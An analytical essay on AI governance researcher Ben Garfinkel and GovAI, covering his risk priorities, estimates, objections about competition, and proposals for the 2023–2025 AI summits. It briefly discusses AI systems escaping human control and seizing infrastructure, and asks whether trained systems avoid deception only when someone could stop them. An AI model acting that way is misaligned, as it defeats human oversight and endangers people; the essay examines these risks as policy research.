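In his May 2023 interview with Moorhouse and Righetti, Garfinkel said that GovAI concentrated on the lasting effects of AI. He used the Industrial Revolution as an example. The disruption from workers moving to the cities eventually passed, but industrialisation also changed the world permanently. Garfinkel wanted to identify the changes from AI that would still matter decades later. He used this idea to choose topics and saw little reason to raise it with officials. Someone who thinks a military use of AI makes nuclear war more likely can say so without adding that a nuclear war would have lasting effects.

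One of his three main examples was that automation could weaken democracy, which has been common for only about a century. If machines could do all work, including policing, most people's labour would no longer be needed, and they might lose political power as a result. Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, was more hopeful. He expected AI to increase inequality and social tension in rich democracies, but thought economic growth and capable governments might limit the damage. This would require governments to keep responding to their citizens, and Garfinkel worried that full automation would remove their reason to do so.

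Garfinkel also thought AI could raise the risk of war. A leading country might take dangerous risks to avoid being overtaken, or new weapons might make conflicts escalate faster. Better tracking of nuclear weapons could weaken deterrence by threatening a country's ability to retaliate after an attack. He acknowledged that scholars disagree about how much such factors have caused past wars, and that nuclear weapons may have made war between the superpowers less likely.

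His last example was that people could lose control of AI systems that pursue goals with little supervision. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century, such as human extinction, in the low to mid single digits, which was lower than most estimates in his field, where 20% was not unusual. He put the chance that automation would harm democracy at more than 10%. Even so, he thought people who care about AI's long-term effects should prioritize preventing unsafe systems, because they were more likely to make a difference there.

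### Why he puts safety first

Garfinkel starts with two earlier transformations, farming and industrialisation. Farming led to dense populations, states and rulers, and probably to more slavery and disease. Someone in the Near East in 10,000 BC who foresaw all this could have done very little about it, because farming societies could support more people and take land from hunter-gatherers. Even an agreement not to farm that lasted 5,000 years would only have delayed the result, since somebody would eventually have started planting. Similarly, countries that held back from industrialising became easier to colonise or pressure.

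In the handbook chapter *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) argued that these two revolutions would be the closest parallels if AI replaced human labour in most areas. He also found that technologies with many uses usually transform societies very gradually. Slow change gives people more time to respond, but the extra time did not help the hunter-gatherers, because the competition never stopped.

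Foresight is more useful when several stable outcomes are possible and early decisions help determine which one occurs. Garfinkel thought AI safety might be such a case, since almost everyone wants AI systems to do what their users intend. If researchers find reliable ways to make systems safe, or at least recognise unsafe ones, developers should want to use them. Trustworthy systems could then help defend against the occasional dangerous one. But if a developer releases a dangerous system before those methods exist, it could kill everyone or permanently take control of important infrastructure. More safety researchers, better auditing and less hurried releases could all make the good outcome more likely.

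His ranking therefore depends on how much of each risk people can remove. Suppose loss of control has a 4% chance of happening and good work could cut that by a quarter, while democratic decline has a 20% chance and good work could cut that by a fiftieth. Safety work would then lower the first risk by one percentage point, and work on democracy would lower the second by 0.4 points. These numbers are illustrative, since Garfinkel did not estimate how much either kind of work could achieve, and different guesses could reverse the order.

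One objection is that Garfinkel underestimates what past policy achieved. Brookings' *History's message about regulating AI* argues that government responses were crucial in limiting the harms of earlier technologies. This is compatible with his view of the very long run, because a government can make factories safer without changing the fact that its country industrialises. But the objection suggests that "lasting" is a demanding test, which could lead researchers to neglect harms that policy can reduce within a generation.

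A more damaging objection is that competition also affects safety. Developers will readily adopt safety methods that have no drawbacks for them, but if a method causes delays or makes a product less useful, a company that skips it gains an advantage. Garfinkel himself thought Microsoft and Google had released chatbots too early in 2023, because Microsoft hoped to win the search market and Google was afraid of losing it. He could not imagine a company knowingly releasing a system with a 50% chance of killing everyone, but found it much easier to imagine one ignoring a 0.25% chance of a major catastrophe. If developers took that smaller risk 20 times, and the risks were independent, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 5%.

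The problem is worse between countries, because no higher authority can enforce an agreement and falling behind may mean military defeat. Garfinkel mentioned accounts he had not confirmed that some physicists on the Manhattan Project thought the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. He thought people in a world war might rationally accept some risk of that kind.

It is also unclear whether avoiding a catastrophe once would end the danger. Garfinkel raised this problem when discussing nuclear war. He guessed that if the Cold War were rerun many times, the superpowers would use nuclear weapons in at least a tenth of the reruns, so the peaceful outcome was partly luck. The risk of nuclear war also outlasted the Cold War. A constant risk of 1% a year would add up to a 63% chance of war over a century, and to near certainty over a long enough period. If the yearly risk instead halved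 every decade, the total would stay below 20% over any length of time.

AI safety requires a similar decline in risk, because developers will keep building new systems. Garfinkel answered that safe AI could provide lasting defences, which is plausible but depends on defence keeping up with attack. His argument is still a good reason to work on safety early, but a weaker reason to rank safety above the problem of competition, because safety methods only help if companies and governments can use them without falling too far behind their competitors.

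### The evidence he wants

Garfinkel's demand for better evidence goes back to 2020, when he criticised the classic arguments for AI catastrophe on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Restating his criticism in 2023, he said that books such as Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* relied on AI suddenly improving by rewriting its own code, whereas modern systems improve through long training on large amounts of data. He also thought people had concluded too quickly that developers would build harmful AI systems because most possible systems would harm people. He pointed out that most possible aeroplanes have some windows open, but engineers do not choose designs at random.

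Garfinkel expected further study to reassure people who had just encountered a new risk, since they may have heard only the worrying considerations. He thought this had happened with the most extreme fears about climate change. But he still took the danger from AI seriously, and allowed perhaps a 10% chance that the arguments for catastrophe would turn out to be very strong once somebody filled in the gaps. That chance makes research valuable even to someone who expects it to be reassuring.

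One unresolved question was whether AI systems that developers repeatedly penalise for violence or deception would learn to avoid such behaviour in general, or only when somebody could stop them. Garfinkel thought his colleagues too quickly dismissed the possibility that the systems would learn a general aversion. Evolution sometimes rewarded human violence, yet most people have a strong aversion to killing, and feel some of it even when killing animals or fighting with drones. The comparison only partly reassured him, because some people lack this aversion and others have developed goals that nobody could have predicted from evolution, such as concern for digital minds in distant galaxies.

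Most of the questions he wanted answered were more practical. He considered AI governance an immature field, partly because researchers had spent years either speculating about future systems or trying to draw loose lessons from existing ones, such as Facebook's news feed. By 2023, AI systems were advanced enough to make the connection between existing and future systems clearer. The field also had very few people. Garfinkel was confident that fewer than ten people in the world understood both how the United States makes regulations and how very advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. He did not regard any topic as fully covered, even when colleagues said somebody was already working on it.

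For example, he wanted to know whether any US agency already had the legal power to stop a company from training a dangerous model, or whether Congress would need to pass a new law. He had asked many people and found no paper on the subject. A GovAI fellow with a background in philosophy had been studying it for two months, and Garfinkel thought the fellow probably already understood it better than anyone else.

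Another question was whether the government should make it harder for large AI companies to buy small ones. Even someone who cared only about preventing accidents would find this hard to answer. Mergers could speed up progress by combining resources, or slow it down by reducing competition and the variety of approaches. Slower progress might leave more time for safety work, but it could also shrink an American lead that would allow a pause later. Having more independent companies would also make it more likely that one of them is reckless. Garfinkel used the example to show that the field needs people who can reason through a policy's uncertain effects, as well as people who know the law or the technology.

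He thought GovAI's role was to help the few governments and companies that matter most, both by answering their current questions and by preparing people and ideas for later decisions. Some of this preparation was persuasion. For example, if a company wanted to keep a model's code and parameters private for safety reasons, he thought it would help if earlier articles and discussions had already made that choice seem responsible. This conflicts slightly with GovAI's plan, when it set up its Policy Team, to leave most advocacy to others.

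In a 2024 paper, which GovAI summarised in its report for that year, Garfinkel and four colleagues asked how specific AI regulation should be. A regulator can set a broad principle, such as that systems must be safe, or a precise rule, such as a required test for dangerous capabilities. Garfinkel and his colleagues recommended choosing a point between these extremes for each requirement and adjusting it over time. This flexibility suits a field with so many open questions, because a detailed rule could commit companies to a test that soon becomes outdated. Broad principles, however, give companies more room to decide what counts as safe.

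### Proposals for three summits

Garfinkel also co-wrote proposals for the first three global AI summits. GovAI published them as the authors' views rather than its own. For the British summit of November 2023, Garfinkel and Heim wrote *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?* It reported ideas from a small expert workshop that GovAI had held without government involvement, and grouped them into six possible outcomes, from joint statements by governments to commitments by companies.

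Several participants also argued for inviting China to the summit, because bodies such as the G7 would probably exclude it and because it would be more willing to accept rules it had helped to write. Export controls on advanced chips would probably only delay China's ability to build dangerous models, so its safety policies would matter to everyone. One participant disagreed because China's presence could make the summit less productive. Garfinkel and Heim presented the decision as a trade-off.

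In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues wanted the Seoul summit of May 2024 to clarify the risks, show progress since the first meeting and set long-term goals. They were most concerned that governments would lose interest. Countries notice how much effort others put in, so declining ambition could spread.

By January 2025, the agenda for the Paris summit had grown to five tracks, including culture and the future of work, and France had invited about 90 countries. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues including Garfinkel, acknowledges some benefits in this but favours a focus on advanced AI. It calls for the Paris summit to secure the future of the summits, attract senior American and Chinese officials, and check progress on earlier promises. The table compares some of the main proposals with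 what followed.

| Summit | Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2023 | Governments issue a joint statement on AI risks | 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration |
| | Companies make safety commitments | Seven companies published reports on their safety practices |
| | Governments agree to hold more summits | South Korea and France agreed to host |
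| | Governments prepare new international institutions | National AI safety institutes later formed a network with ten members |
| Seoul, 2024 | Scientists present early findings on AI risks | They published an interim international report |
| | Companies promise to develop, share and follow safety policies | 16 companies signed safety commitments and agreed to publish frameworks |
| | Governments set up a working group on new institutions | Dennis and colleagues did not list one among the summits' results |
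| Paris, 2025 | The United States and China renew their support | China signed the final declaration, but the United States and Britain did not |

Many of the proposals for the first two summits came about, but this does not show that the posts caused them to. The British government had said it wanted coordinated international action before Garfinkel and Heim wrote. According to *On the UK Summit*, their post appeared on 10 July 2023, and an official in the prime minister's office shared the government's objectives two months later. These included a shared understanding of the risks and a process for further cooperation, both on the workshop's list. GovAI was advising British officials at the time and may have influenced them, but many others were making similar suggestions.

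The results were also weaker than the proposals. CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2* called the Bletchley Declaration, the first summit's main product, a "statement of intent". The companies' promises at Seoul were voluntary, and GovAI researchers later criticised Anthropic for dropping its implied commitment to pause development. Including China early helped to win its support in 2023, but China did not sign the governments' declaration at Seoul, and Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company to join the safety commitments there.

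Other critics thought the first summit had chosen the wrong problems. *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) argues that distant dangers may be easier for governments and companies to agree on than misinformation, copyright and threats to elections. Dennis and colleagues welcomed the discussion of wider issues at the Paris summit, but they still thought the summits should specialise in advanced AI because no other international forum did.

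In January 2025, Garfinkel also co-wrote a policy memo with 29 others, *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025). With so many authors, it is weak evidence of his personal priorities. Cooperation between the great powers was still an open problem in December 2026, when Krasodomski (2026) argued in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that Britain could use its G20 presidency to seek global safeguards against losing control of AI, but would need the support of the United States and China.

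### A change of emphasis

Garfinkel's notes at the front of GovAI's annual reports show how his public message developed, though they are institutional statements written partly for donors and partners. In the report for 2023, he wrote that governments and companies felt pressure to act on AI but did not know what to do. He mentioned that society might lose control of the technology, and he cited a letter in which the heads of leading AI companies suggested that it might threaten human survival.

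A year later, he gave equal space to the concern that technical barriers or regulation might prevent AI's benefits. He attributed this concern to "some commentators", often the same people who worried about the dangers. He still listed loss of control among those dangers, after biological weapons, unemployment and cyberattacks.

At the start of 2026, Garfinkel wrote in GovAI's report for 2025 that AI had begun to transform the world. He now asked how decision-makers could ensure that "valuable AI systems are developed quickly and adopted widely", as well as how they could protect the public. The harms he named ranged from economic disruption to threats to national security. He did not mention loss of control, which in 2023 he had considered the most important risk to work on.

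Circumstances explain part of the change. In 2023, many of AI's benefits were still predictions. By 2026, people with no technical background were using AI to build complex software, and Garfinkel could cite its growing use in cyberattacks and cyberdefence. Questions about adoption had become more urgent because officials had to deal with a technology that people were already using.

The audience had changed too, because GovAI was expanding in Washington, where the new administration was more interested in national security than in safety. Dennis and colleagues had advised the Paris organisers to put security at the centre of the agenda to keep the United States involved. Garfinkel had said in 2023 that officials did not need to hear about AI's lasting effects to take a risk seriously. Both pieces of advice suggest he is willing to describe the same concern differently to different people.

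There is some evidence, though weaker, that Garfinkel really changed his view. In 2023, he regretted the rush to release chatbots and tentatively treated slower American progress as safer. Calling for fast development is hard to reconcile with that, unless "valuable" excludes the systems he considers dangerous. A government could, for instance, speed up medical uses of AI while delaying models that might help terrorists, but the same general-purpose model may do both. However, GovAI set up new research teams in 2025 on threat modelling and on how companies manage risk, which suggests his view has not changed.

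Changes in circumstances and audience are therefore the more likely explanation. Garfinkel does not seem to have revised his estimate of the danger in any public talk or interview from 2025 or 2026, so the latest figure is the one he gave in May 2023.
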